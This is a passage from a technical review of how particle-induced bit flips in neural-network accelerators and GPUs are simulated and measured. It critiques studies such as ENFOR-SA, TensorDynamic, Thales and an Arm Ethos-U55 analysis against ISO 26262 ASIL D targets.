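The paper's 569-fold speed-up over full-chip simulation comes from a different test. Tonetto and colleagues ran the first layer of ResNet50 entirely in RTL, once on the complete chip, including its processor and memories, and once on the array alone. With a 4 × 4 array, the complete chip took 6 hours 21 minutes and the array alone took 19.8 seconds, a ratio of 1,156. With a 64 × 64 array, the ratio was 199, because the larger array makes up more of the chip. The average over five array sizes was 569. This speed-up comes only from leaving out the rest of the chip, and doesn't include the further time saved by running most of the network in software.

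Tonetto and colleagues checked ENFOR-SA's accuracy against HDFIT. They gave both tools the same random matrices, fault locations and cycles, and the faulty results were identical. Because both tools were simulating the same array, the match shows that ENFOR-SA's shortcut injects faults correctly, but not that the array can represent the whole chip. ENFOR-SA doesn't inject faults into Gemmini's buffers, its activation unit or the control circuits outside the array.

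Software injection exaggerated the danger of faults within the array. Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults and counted a fault as critical if it changed the top label. On average, 2.98% of bit flips injected in software were critical, compared with 0.55% of those injected at RTL, a reported ratio of 5.3. The table shows six of the ten networks.

| Network | Software flips | RTL flips | Ratio |
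|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (vision transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S (vision transformer) | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |

The two transformers account for much of the average gap. For the eight convolutional networks alone, the ratio of the averages is about 2.9. No single correction factor would work for all ten networks, and software injection also ranks them incorrectly. In software, DeiT-T appears nearly four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2, but in RTL MobileNetV2 is slightly more vulnerable.

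Tonetto and colleagues attribute the gap to masking in the hardware, which software injection doesn't model. For instance, a wrong weight has no effect while the array is multiplying it by zero activations. The reuse of inputs probably matters too. The software injection appears to have flipped bits in the layers' inputs, where one wrong number reaches every output that uses it, whereas a flip in an array register affects only part of one block.

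RTL also reveals faults that have no equivalent in PyTorch. Each MAC unit in Gemmini has a "valid" bit, which makes it process the incoming numbers, and a "propagate" bit, which makes it take over the running sum of the unit above. If the valid bit flips to 0, the unit skips one multiplication. If the propagate bit flips to 1 during a calculation, the unit replaces its own sum with its neighbour's and passes the faulty bit down the column, so every unit below does the same. Faults near the top therefore do the most damage. Errors in the registers that hold weights do the most damage in the first columns, because weights in this setup move from left to right and an early error passes through more units. A designer who can protect only some units could start with those near the top and in the first columns.

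### Critical registers in an 8-bit pipeline

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, compared the registers along the whole arithmetic pipeline of another systolic accelerator. They didn't test their RTL simulation against a physical chip or another tool.

Weights and activations in this design have 8 bits, but the running sums need 32 bits to avoid overflow. The critical registers were the 32-bit ones that carry partial sums through the array and the 32-bit accumulators below it. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the label.

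The difference in range between 8-bit inputs and 32-bit sums explains most of this. Flipping the most important bit of an 8-bit activation changes it by 128, so its product with an 8-bit weight changes by at most 16,384. A flip in a high bit of a 32-bit sum can change it by more than a billion. A rounding stage then scales the sum back to 8 bits and clips anything too large, so even an error that large produces an output of 127 or −128. Rounding also discards the lowest bits of the sum, along with any flips in them.

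A register's vulnerability also depends on how long it holds a value. An accumulator holds a sum while the array works through many blocks, which gives a particle more time to hit a value that is still in use. The pooling stage's registers also hold values for longer. In one network with a 2 × 2 array, almost 18% of flips in the pooling registers changed the output numbers, but hardly any changed the label, because these registers have only 8 bits.

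The risk depended heavily on the network and task. The table gives the approximate share of bit flips in the accumulator, the most sensitive register, that changed the label.

| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Flips that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | handwritten digits | 96.9% | 25% |
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| LeNet | small colour photos | 70.8% | 30% |

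Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's twelvefold increase to the harder task, which leaves the network less certain of its answers, so a smaller error can change them. The neutron tests of vision transformers showed a similar effect with low-confidence images.

All three networks are much smaller than a modern detector, so their percentages are a poor guide to how one would behave. The register ranking is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the width of the numbers and how long they stay in the chip. It also depends on array size, since partial-sum registers became less sensitive in larger arrays.

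### Layer outputs against tensor-core results

NVIDIA doesn't publish RTL for its tensor cores, so researchers need another reference for GPUs. In *TensorDynamic* (2026), Jia, Chung and colleagues injected faults at the machine-instruction level on a real A100, a data-centre GPU. Their tool changes the result register of a tensor-core instruction as soon as the instruction finishes. They tested three image classifiers and the object detector YOLOv9, comparing these faults with ones that PyTorchFI and MRFI injected into layer outputs.

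The faults matched in number and size, with 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 in each run. In one set of tests, each fault flipped bit 30 of a 32-bit register, the highest exponent bit in FP32. In the other, each fault multiplied the value by a factor between 10 and 1,000. In both sets, faults in layer outputs generally did more damage, and the gap widened as the faults became more numerous or larger.

The often-quoted factor of 20 to 200 comes from a follow-up test that multiplied values instead of flipping bits. The baseline multiplied 500 layer outputs by 1,000, which reduced ResNet20's accuracy to 15.92% and ShuffleNetV2's to 29.66%. To do similar damage through the tensor cores, Jia and colleagues typically needed 10,000 to 100,000 faults, or 20 to 200 times as many, and often also had to make each fault 10 to 100 times larger. Even then, MobileNetV2 often remained more accurate than the 58.29%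 it scored in the baseline test.

The first of three proposed causes is that some result registers contain zero. Multiplying zero by 1,000 changes nothing, and flipping bit 30 of zero produces only 2.0. But on average only 8.3% to 14.8% of the registers held zero, depending on the network. Even if every fault in those registers had no effect, an experimenter would need at most 1.17 times as many faults to compensate.

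The second is the structure of the operation. Jia and colleagues multiplied tensor-core results by 50 in a stand-alone convolution and a stand-alone matrix multiplication.

| Measure | Convolution | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Changed outputs per 100 injected faults | 85.2 | 100.2 |
| Mean squared error | 0.051 | 7.206 |

Convolution masked about 15% of the faults and kept the errors much smaller. The experiment shows that the type of operation matters. Because both columns describe faults in tensor cores, it doesn't measure how much more damage faults in the finished output would do to the same convolution.

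The third cause is timing, which seems more likely to produce a large gap. A tensor core builds up each output over many instructions, while PyTorchFI changes the output after the last one. Suppose an output is the sum of ten steps of 1. An error that multiplies the finished sum by 1,000 gives 10,000, but the same error after the first step gives 1,000 + 9 = 1,009. Jia and colleagues describe this difference but don't test how much of the gap it explains. Timing would matter less for flips in bit 30, which turn most small values into enormous ones at any stage.

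TensorDynamic's choice of targets may also contribute. It injects faults into the first threads that reach the chosen instruction. Jia and colleagues regard these as a random subset because the GPU's scheduling varies from run to run. But if the first threads tend to compute neighbouring outputs, the faults would be concentrated in a few of the 100 images that the classifiers process together. Hundreds of errors in one image can spoil only that image's classification, but spread over the batch they could spoil many. The paper doesn't compare how the two methods distribute faults over the images.

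Other features of the experiment limit how well the factor applies to soft errors. Particles normally cause one fault at a time, but the smallest test used ten, and the factor comes from a baseline of 500 faults. Since the gap shrank with fewer faults, it may be much smaller for a single one. Every fault also flipped bit 30, which is nearly the worst case, so the results are weak evidence about the other 31 positions.

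The two methods didn't necessarily inject faults into the same layers either. A GPU runs a network as a series of kernels, small programs that don't correspond neatly to layers. Jia and colleagues divided each run into intervals and paired kernels with layers at similar relative positions. Because layers differ in sensitivity, a mismatch could change the result in either direction.

TensorDynamic's reference for comparison is also incomplete. A result register on a real GPU is closer to the hardware than a PyTorch tensor, but changing it still relies on an assumption about what a particle strike does. TensorDynamic changes the results of individual threads and includes no faults in schedulers or other control circuits. In the neutron-beam work, single flips at this same level underestimated critical errors, partly because they didn't reproduce faults that corrupt a whole warp. TensorDynamic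 is therefore good evidence that the point of injection matters, but it doesn't establish that layer-output injection overestimates the effect of real particle strikes.

### How much the control logic matters

*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared software injection with a more detailed method, once with global control faults and once without. It measured a network's average accuracy given that one flip-flop has flipped.

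Their method builds on FIdelity and also accounts for how long the chip holds each value, which most software tools ignore. The chance that a fault hits a particular value is roughly

$$p = \frac{\text{layer's share of running time} \times \text{share of flip-flops for this type of value}}{\text{number of such values in the layer}}$$

Suppose 30% of the flip-flops hold weights. In a layer with 3,000 weights that takes 10% of the running time, each weight receives 0.001% of all faults. In a layer with 300,000 weights that takes 1% of the time, each receives a thousandth of that. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that a weight in YOLOv3's first convolutional layer is about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth.

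RTL simulation was again the reference. For one small layer on a 32 × 32 systolic array, the team injected every possible single-bit fault, 2.63 billion of them, and the formula's probabilities matched the results almost perfectly. They also checked the predicted accuracy of two complete networks, though on only 20 images. CifarNet used only about 26% of the array's capacity, and accounting for the idle hardware brought the prediction closer to RTL. Its average accuracy under faults was 93.1% in RTL, while the method predicted 89.0% when it assumed that every flip-flop was always busy and 92.4% when it used the actual utilization.

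When control faults were included, software injection greatly underestimated the damage. For AlexNet, it predicted an accuracy loss of 0.7%, while the detailed method gave 11.4%. For YOLOv3, the losses were 1.2 and 8.2 points of mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed that global control never failed, software injection predicted slightly more damage than the detailed method for every network, because a flipped weight in software corrupts every output that uses it.

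Leaving out control logic can thus turn an underestimate into an overestimate, as the opposite results of FIdelity and ENFOR-SA also suggest. But the size of the control effect in *Thales* depends largely on the assumption that a network's accuracy drops to zero whenever a global control flip-flop fails. These make up 11.3% of NVDLA's flip-flops by the study's count, so the assumption alone accounts for most of AlexNet's 11.4% loss.

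Tyagi and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that such faults usually crash the accelerator, and cite FIdelity. FIdelity's own RTL results don't support this. Of the 1,628 global control faults that had an effect, only 72 made the simulation time out, and the other 1,556 produced wrong numbers. Crashes were more common on the systolic array in *Thales*, where they resulted from 4.8% to 7.1% of all faults, while control flip-flops of both kinds made up 17% of the total. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these crashes from silent wrong outputs.

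## Arm's Ethos-U55 against the strictest automotive level

Tyagi and several new co-authors next applied the estimation method from *Thales* to a commercial product, the Ethos-U55, a small accelerator that Arm licenses for embedded devices. They obtained its RTL through Arm's university programme. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* reports more than two million injections for each of three networks and concludes that all four sizes of the accelerator miss ASIL D. The study's ranking of the accelerator's blocks is useful to designers, but its conclusion about ASIL D is much weaker because it depends on two doubtful assumptions. One makes the limit too loose, and the other makes it too strict.

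### The accelerator and the campaign

A small Cortex-M processor controls the U55. Slides by Arm (2020) list versions that perform 32, 64, 128 or 256 multiplications per clock cycle. Chip makers put it into products such as wearables and security cameras, and the study also mentions driver-monitoring systems in cars. The U55 doesn't support conventional object detectors, so the team ran two image classifiers, CifarNet (1.1 million parameters) and ResNet-18 (11.2 million), and a speech recogniser, Wav2Letter (23 million).

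Each injection flipped the bit in one flip-flop during one cycle, and the simulation then ran the rest of the network. For the classifiers, an SDC was a change in the top label. For Wav2Letter, the paper defines it as a decrease in the word error rate, which must be a mistake for an increase.

Two million injections give a sampling error below 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, well below the 1% the team claims. That holds for a whole network but not for a small block, and the paper doesn't state how many images or recordings the runs covered. In *When zero becomes one*, an interview published by Arm (Pickard, 2024), Tyagi puts the number of bit flips at six to seven billion. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the two million injections, though the campaign behind *Thales* alone had 2.63 billion.

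The team left out crashes, arguing that they are easier to detect than silent errors. It also injected no faults into memories, assuming that ECC or parity protects them. The U55 that Arm sells may not have that protection. Arm's *AI Innovation for Edge and Endpoint Devices*, the product page for the later Ethos-U65, lists ECC "added into internal RAMs" as an improvement, which suggests the U55 lacks it. Ten kilobytes of unprotected buffer would add about 82,000 vulnerable bits, possibly more than all the flip-flops in the smallest version.

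### Small blocks with large effects

The table summarises what each block does and how sensitive it was.

| Block | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal unit | controls the order in which data pass through the MAC array | most sensitive block |
| Weight decoder | unpacks weights and sends them to the MAC array | high SDC rate for its area |
| DMA controller | moves data between external and on-chip memory | similar to the weight decoder, with twice the area |
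| MAC array | multiplies and adds | varies with the size of the array |
| Activation unit | adds biases and applies activation functions | far less sensitive than the traversal unit, with almost the same area |
| Register file | holds configuration values | very few errors, according to Tyagi |
| Clock and power module | supplies the clock | crashes but no SDCs |

A small block can rank first only if a large share of its flips cause SDCs. In the interview, Tyagi says some blocks could produce errors 30% to 40% of the time.

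The traversal unit has a high share because it controls where data go. The U55 keeps each running sum in place while weights and activations move through the array, and the traversal unit has to match the right inputs to each sum. If a bit in the traversal unit flips, the MAC array can do every multiplication correctly and still produce a whole group of wrong outputs. A flip in the activation unit usually damages a number that the MAC array has already computed. The activation function may hide the error, and if it doesn't, the network can often tolerate one slightly wrong value.

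Errors in the weight decoder spread because the MAC array uses each weight many times. Compression may make this worse. The U55 stores its weights with lossless compression and decompresses them inside the accelerator, according to SoC Labs' *Ethos-U55*. In many compressed formats, one wrong bit changes where the next value begins, so a single flip can corrupt a run of weights. The study doesn't separate this effect from the effect of reusing weights.

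The DMA controller, by contrast, is large but often idle, because the U55 reuses data heavily and seldom fetches more from outside. Many flips therefore hit bits that are not in use.

Tyagi says in the interview that the registers in the register file work correctly in 99.99% of scenarios and need no extra attention. This is harder to reconcile with earlier work, because FIdelity counts every fault in an active flip-flop of this kind as a failure. If the U55 reads most of its settings only once, at the start of an operation, a later flip in those settings would have no effect, which would explain the difference. In that case, designers can't assume that a block is equally sensitive in another accelerator without checking how it works there.

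### Array size, workload and manufacturing process

The SDC rate generally rose with the size of the MAC array, and the 32-MAC version had the lowest rate. The array's sensitivity changed with its size because a larger array divides the work differently and reuses each weight and activation a different number of times. The sensitivity of the other blocks changed too, since they have to deliver data in pieces that fit the array.

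CifarNet had the lowest SDC rate on every version and Wav2Letter the highest. The study counts errors per inference, and a larger network usually runs for longer, which gives particles more time to strike, so Wav2Letter's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that speech recognition is more fragile. The ranking of hardware blocks by sensitivity depended on the network. The DMA controller was more sensitive than the activation unit with ResNet-18, but not necessarily with CifarNet, so protection designed around one network may leave another exposed.

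The team compared manufacturing processes without running new injections, by combining the same sensitivities with published flip-flop upset rates of 50 FIT per megabyte at 16 nanometres and 10 at 7 nanometres. Block SDC rates were on average 3.3 times lower at 7 nanometres than at 16. The inputs suggest a reduction of at least five times, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Both upset rates cover only alpha particles, so the true rates, which also include neutrons, are higher. *Thales* assumed 600 FIT per megabyte, twelve times the 16-nanometre figure.

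The team added single-event transients through a formula instead of simulating them. It estimates the rate at which pulses in logic corrupt a storage element, relative to the upset rate of a latch:

$$\frac{SER_{logic}}{SER_{latch}} \approx L \times f \times M \times \frac{k^{\,d+1}-1}{k-1}$$

Here *L* is the share of pulses that reach a storage element, *f* the clock frequency in gigahertz, *M* a measured contribution per gate, *k* the average number of inputs per gate and *d* the depth of the logic. The last fraction approximates the number of gates that feed one latch. The team set *L* to 1, which makes the result an upper bound, and used *f* = 1, *d* = 3.5 and *M* = 0.5% at 16 nanometres.

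With two inputs per gate, about 22 gates feed each latch, and transients in those gates add 11% to the latch's error rate. With three inputs per gate, they would add 17%. The paper doesn't give the average number of inputs that the team measured. It takes a flip-flop's error rate as twice a latch's, so the increase for two-input gates equals about 5% of a flip-flop's rate.

Including transients raised the SDC rate of every block. The paper argues that transients matter more in newer processes, but its value of *M* at 7 nanometres is a tenth of that at 16. This suggests that transients matter less at 7 nanometres, even relative to flip-flop upsets.

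### From one flip-flop to one inference

To compare the accelerator with ASIL D, the team calculated the probability that one inference ends in an SDC. The calculation starts with the chance that a given flip-flop flips in a given clock cycle:

$$P = \frac{\text{FIT per megabyte}}{2^{20} \times 8 \times 10^{9} \times 3600 \times f}$$

In this formula *f* is in hertz. With 50 FIT per megabyte and a 1 GHz clock, the steps are:

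1. A megabyte has about 8.4 million bits, so each flip-flop has a rate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ FIT.
2. Dividing by a billion gives 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ flips per hour.
3. Dividing by 3,600 gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ flips per second.
4. Dividing by a billion cycles per second gives 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ flips per cycle.

The paper's text gives the probability as about 10⁻¹⁸, which is the value per second. The mistake probably didn't affect the results, because a probability a billion times too high would have produced SDC rates far above the published rates of around 10⁻¹⁵ per inference.

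The team then added up the blocks:

$$SDC_{inference} \approx P \sum_b N_b\, s_b$$

*N_b* is the number of fault sites in block *b*, calculated as its flip-flops times the cycles in one inference, and *s_b* is the share of flips there that cause an SDC. In a hypothetical example, a block has 5,000 flip-flops, an inference takes 300,000 cycles, and 20% of flips in the block cause an SDC. The block then has 1.5 billion fault sites and an SDC probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ per inference. If each inference takes 0.3 milliseconds, the accelerator completes 12 million an hour, so the block contributes 0.006 FIT.

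Multiplying 5,000 flip-flops by 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ FIT and by 20% gives the same 0.006 FIT. Clock speed and running time cancel out if the accelerator runs continuously. The comparison with ASIL D doesn't need a per-inference calculation, which risks using different running times for the measured rate and the limit.

### An area budget that doesn't fit the chip

The team allotted 10 FIT to a complete driving chip, although ISO 26262 sets that target for a safety goal. It then gave the accelerator a portion equal to its share of the chip's area, using Tesla's FSD chip as the reference. The paper lists shares of 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.27 for the four versions, and the same four numbers as budgets in FIT.

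These can't both be right, because a share of 0.12 would give a budget of 1.2 FIT. The published limit for the smallest version, 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ SDCs per inference, also requires 1.2 FIT:

$$\frac{1.2}{10^{9} \times 3600\ \text{s}} \times 0.0003\ \text{s} = 0.1 \times 10^{-15}$$

A budget of 0.12 FIT would give a limit ten times lower. Apart from rounding, the limits for the other three versions also match their shares of the chip, so the team evidently calculated with the correct shares, 12% to 27%, and misprinted the budgets.

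But the U55 is much too small to fill 12% of a driving chip. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* gives the area of Tesla's chip as 260 square millimetres, so 12% would be 31. Arm's *Embedded ML Inference for Cortex-M Systems* gives the U55's area as about 0.1 square millimetres, or 0.04% of Tesla's chip. If the largest U55 filled 27% of the chip, it would cover 70 square millimetres, more than the 47.5 or so that WikiChip lists for Tesla's own neural processing hardware. That hardware has two units, each with 9,216 MAC circuits, 36 times as many as the largest U55.

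The shares look more reasonable as percentages. At 0.12% to 0.27% of the Tesla chip, the U55 would occupy 0.3 to 0.7 square millimetres. Arm lists the U65, which offers twice the U55's performance, at 0.6 square millimetres at 16 nanometres. Mistaking percentages for fractions would explain the numbers, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

| Assumed share of the chip | Area (mm²) | Budget (FIT) | SDC limit per 0.3 ms inference |
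|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, which gives the published limit | 31 | 1.2 | 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1.2%, which matches the printed budget | 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.12%, if the shares are percentages | 0.31 | 0.012 | 0.001 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.04%, from Arm's stated area | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0003 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

By the team's own rule, then, the limit should be 100 to 300 times stricter, and the accelerator would miss it by a much wider margin. Correcting the running time would have the opposite effect. The team calls 0.3 milliseconds conservative and says it covers the slowest network, but the 32-MAC version can do at most 9.6 million multiplications in that time at 1 GHz. Wav2Letter has 23 million parameters, and using each weight just once would take that version about 0.7 milliseconds. ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for a standard photograph, which would take at least 7 milliseconds on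 the largest version and 56 on the smallest.

The team probably didn't use the same 0.3 milliseconds for the measured SDC rates, so an error in that running time wouldn't cancel out. The paper reports a rate of about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a partly protected accelerator. Over 0.3 milliseconds, this corresponds to 3.6 FIT, the raw upset rate of 600,000 flip-flops. An accelerator of less than one square millimetre is very unlikely to have that many, and every flip in them would also have to change the answer. The measured rates make more sense if they cover the networks' real, longer running times. In that case the limit per inference should use those times too, which for ResNet-18 would raise it by a factor of between 23 and 190, depending on the version.

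The two corrections could nearly cancel for the smallest version, or leave a large gap in either direction, so the published comparison doesn't show whether the U55 meets the team's criterion. Calculating directly in FIT gives a clearer idea. If the accelerator has 30,000 flip-flops, their total upset rate at 50 FIT per megabyte is 0.18 FIT. A budget of 0.004 to 0.012 FIT would then allow at most about 2% to 7% of flips to cause an SDC. Flips in some blocks cause failures 30% to 40% of the time, so an unprotected U55 might well exceed the budget.

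Yet even if every one of those flips caused an SDC, 0.18 FIT would be less than 2% of a 10 FIT allowance. *Thales* assumes 600 FIT per megabyte, which would raise the total to 2.1 FIT. The accelerator fails the safety level despite its low absolute failure rate because the allowance is divided in proportion to area. That method is simple, but a block's area has nothing to do with how dangerous its errors are, so a carmaker could reasonably give a small accelerator with an important task a larger share.

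### Duplication, hardening and a mixture

The study's protection results all use the published limits. They are still informative about which kind of protection suits which block. The team compared three remedies:

- **Dual modular redundancy** runs two copies of a block and compares their outputs. It more than doubles the block's area, because the comparison logic adds another 7.3% to 13.5% at 16 nanometres.
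- **Quatro flip-flops** are much harder to upset but can still capture a transient from the logic. Their listed area cost is 157%.
- **TSPC-DICE flip-flops** filter out transients but reduce direct upsets by only 25%. Their listed area cost is 46%.

Duplicating nearly every block met the limit but roughly doubled the accelerator's area. The calculation sets a duplicated block's SDC rate to zero because a mismatch between the two copies reveals the error. The error still interrupts the system, which has to run the inference again or switch to a safe state.

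Neither type of hardened flip-flop met the limit alone. Using Quatro flip-flops everywhere enlarged the accelerator by about 60% and brought it very close to the limit. However, the paper reports their effect inconsistently. The text gives a 98% reduction in upsets, while the table lists the remaining rate as 0.98, which would be a reduction of only 2%. A 2% reduction could hardly bring the accelerator close to the limit. A 98% reduction should have met it easily when transients were left out, since it would lower even a rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, the top of the paper's plotted scale, to 0.04 × 10⁻¹⁵. The team reports a shortfall even in that case, so captured transients cannot fully explain it. The claim that hardening alone is insufficient therefore needs a recalculation.

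The designs that met the limit with the least overhead combined the remedies. Li and colleagues varied the hardening by bit position, whereas this study applied one remedy to each whole block. The table lists the choices at 16 nanometres.

| Block | 32 and 64 MACs | 128 MACs | 256 MACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal unit | duplicated | duplicated | duplicated |
| Weight decoder | duplicated | duplicated | duplicated |
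| Activation unit | Quatro | duplicated | duplicated |
| DMA controller | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE | duplicated |
| MAC array | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE | duplicated |
| Register file | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE |

Duplicating the traversal unit and weight decoder removes the two worst sources of silent errors and adds only a modest amount of area. The larger versions need more duplication because each of their blocks contributes more errors, and the 256-MAC version needs it in every block except the register file. Duplicating only some blocks therefore saves area mainly in the smaller versions.

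The protection choices at 7 nanometres are almost the same as those at 16 nanometres, which is surprising. At 16 nanometres, protection that added 15% to the area cut the SDC rate to about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the rates at 7 nanometres are 3.3 times lower, the same protection should give about 0.09 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is already below the strictest published limit.

The paper's abstract gives the area overhead of the mixed design as 38%, but the results section gives 53% as the lowest overhead that meets the target. The same section also describes a first step of 15% and a further 30%, which add up to 45%. Moving to 7 nanometres doesn't explain the 38% either, because the team reports an overhead 21.7% lower there, which would reduce 53% to about 41%. Since the paper never derives the 38%, 53% is the safer figure for a 16-nanometre design.

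Even the 53% figure applies only to the published limit. If the accelerator's share of the chip is closer to 0.1% and the running time stays at 0.3 milliseconds, the limit falls about a hundredfold. Because TSPC-DICE flip-flops prevent only a quarter of direct upsets, a designer would then have to duplicate or harden the DMA controller and MAC array much more heavily, losing most of the area saving.

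## Driving computers: protection and makers' evidence

The computers that run a car's driving networks are much larger than the Ethos-U55, with several processors and tens of megabytes of on-chip memory, and some have a second copy of the whole chip. Their makers publish much more about protecting them than about how often the protection fails. An NVIDIA engineer has reported neutron tests in which ECC left no silent errors, and Tesla has described two chips that check each other's plans. Neither company appears to have published a FIT rate for the errors that get past the protection.

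### Diagnostic coverage and the single-point fault metric

ISO 26262 sets targets for the quality of protection as well as for the failure rate. Diagnostic coverage is the share of faults in a piece of hardware that a safety mechanism detects. The mechanism can be a circuit, such as ECC, or software, such as a test program that runs while the car is on. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) combines the results for all the hardware behind a safety goal:

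$$SPFM = 1 - \frac{\sum \lambda_{residual}}{\sum \lambda}$$

Here λ is the total failure rate of each part, and λ_residual is the rate of faults that no mechanism catches and that could violate the goal by themselves. *Diverse Redundancy & Testability* (Saxena, 2021), a set of slides by an NVIDIA engineer, lists the targets.

| Level | SPFM | Latent-fault metric | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
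| ASIL B | 90% | 60% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | 97% | 80% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | 99% | 90% | 10 FIT |

Saxena lists the SPFM target separately for permanent and transient faults. The latent-fault metric covers faults that cause no error on their own but disable a protection, such as a defect in the ECC circuit that stays hidden until a bit flips.

Take an invented driving chip and count only its soft errors.

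| Structure | Raw rate (FIT) | Share dangerous | Dangerous (FIT) | Share detected | Residue (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories with ECC | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 99.5% | 5 |
| Arithmetic flip-flops | 800 | 2% | 16 | 0% | 16 |
| Control flip-flops | 200 | 10% | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Total | 21,000 | – | 1,036 | – | 29 |

The SPFM is 1 − 29/21,000, or 99.86%, which passes the ASIL D target. But the residual 29 FIT is nearly three times the ASIL D limit on the failure rate. The percentage is high because the 21,000 FIT total includes harmless faults and comes mostly from well-protected memories. The flip-flops alone would score 97.6% and miss the target.

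The chip in this example passes ASIL D even though its mechanisms detect only 97.2% of the dangerous faults. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor* (Fernandes dos Santos, 2018) overstates the requirement when it says that every component must detect 99% of faults.

The two percentage columns come from fault injection. Engineers inject faults with the mechanism switched off to find the dangerous share, then repeat the test with it switched on to find the detected share. Until they have these results, they can use the typical coverage values that Part 5 of the standard gives for common mechanisms.

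Nabil, Saied and colleagues, in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, measured the share of faults that software checks detected in a small controller that connects a processor to other chips. They ran the controller's circuit on a hardware emulator and its driver software on a simulated processor, then held each of 41 signals at 0 and at 1, which gave 82 faults. A checksum detected 48.7% of them and a time limit 44.0%. Together they detected 91.4%, because the checksum catches wrong data and the time limit catches a stalled controller. The best pair, the time limit and a read-back of the transmitted data, detected 79 of the 82 faults (96.3%). These were stuck-at faults on signals that an analysis tool had picked, so the percentages don't apply to soft errors.

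The team also tried a self-test on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, that runs an inference and compares the result with a stored answer. It detected only about 10% of single faults. Elsewhere the paper gives the same 10% as a loss of accuracy, so the figure is uncertain. A low value is plausible, though, because the test checks only the network's answer, and an error-tolerant network can still give the right answer when there is a fault.

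Part 11 of ISO 26262, new in the 2018 edition, gives guidance on applying the standard to semiconductors but adds no requirements. It explains how to estimate raw failure rates, treat blocks that a chip maker licenses from another company, look for failures with a shared cause, and use fault injection.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, deals mainly with mistakes that a network makes on working hardware, such as missing a cyclist because its training data included too few cyclists at night. Developers have to present a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification has no FIT target of its own and leaves random hardware faults, such as a bit flip that makes a detector miss a cyclist, to ISO 26262.

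### NVIDIA's neutron tests

*Resiliency of automotive object detection networks on GPU architectures* (Lotfi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2019) examines how hardware faults affect the networks that find cars and pedestrians. Saxena co-wrote the paper, and the 2021 slides summarise experiments on the same subject. The slides describe neutron tests at ChipIR and LANSCE with ECC off, with ECC on in DRAM only, and with ECC on in both DRAM and on-chip SRAM.

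With ECC off, at least 44% of the recorded events changed the detector's output. This figure includes both SDCs and a separate class that Saxena calls "inclusion". With ECC on in both memories, no SDCs occurred. Saxena concludes that, unlike classifiers, detection networks are vulnerable to soft errors without protection, and that on-chip protection removes the problem.

How much the zero proves depends on the length of the exposure. The slides give it as 2,000 years of natural neutrons, or about 17.5 million hours. When a test records no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the exposure:

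$$\frac{3}{1.75\times10^{7}\ \text{h}} \approx 1.7\times10^{-7}\ \text{per hour} \approx 170\ \text{FIT}$$

The result is therefore compatible with a silent error rate 17 times the ASIL D limit. However, the slides may understate the exposure, because the flux that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report delivers the equivalent of 2,000 years of natural exposure in about a minute. Showing a rate below 10 FIT would take the equivalent of about 34,000 years without an SDC, or about 20 minutes in that beam, so the experiment is easily feasible.

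Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did find silent errors with ECC on in two of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Saxena doesn't name the GPU in the slides, so it may have had better protection, but a short exposure could also explain the difference.

Permanent faults were harder to catch. In Saxena's injection results, at least 60% of permanent faults, apparently those in the weights, changed the output, compared with fewer than 1.8% of those in the input images. ECC and parity don't detect all permanent faults, so Saxena recommends structural tests when the driver switches the car on or off, plus short periodic tests on the road. These tests do little against soft errors, which are usually gone by the time a test runs. Saxena puts the raw rate of permanent faults in the hundreds of FIT and that of transient faults in the tens of thousands.

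### When a campaign may stop

A campaign with a fixed number of injections can waste months by continuing after the early results have settled the question. But a team that keeps checking its results and stops when they look good will get a biased answer, because the estimate drifts by chance and the team can pick a favourable moment. In *Optimizing Large-Scale Fault Injection Experiments through Martingale Hypothesis*, Hukerikar, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) apply the martingale, an idea from probability theory, to such campaigns. A martingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

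A textbook stopping rule shows why this is useful. Suppose engineers want to show that fewer than 1% of faults are dangerous. They start with a score of 1 and update it after every injection, according to how much better a share of 0.5% would have predicted the outcome than a share of 1%:

- A harmless fault multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005.
- A dangerous fault multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, or 0.5.

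If the true share is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.995}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 1$$

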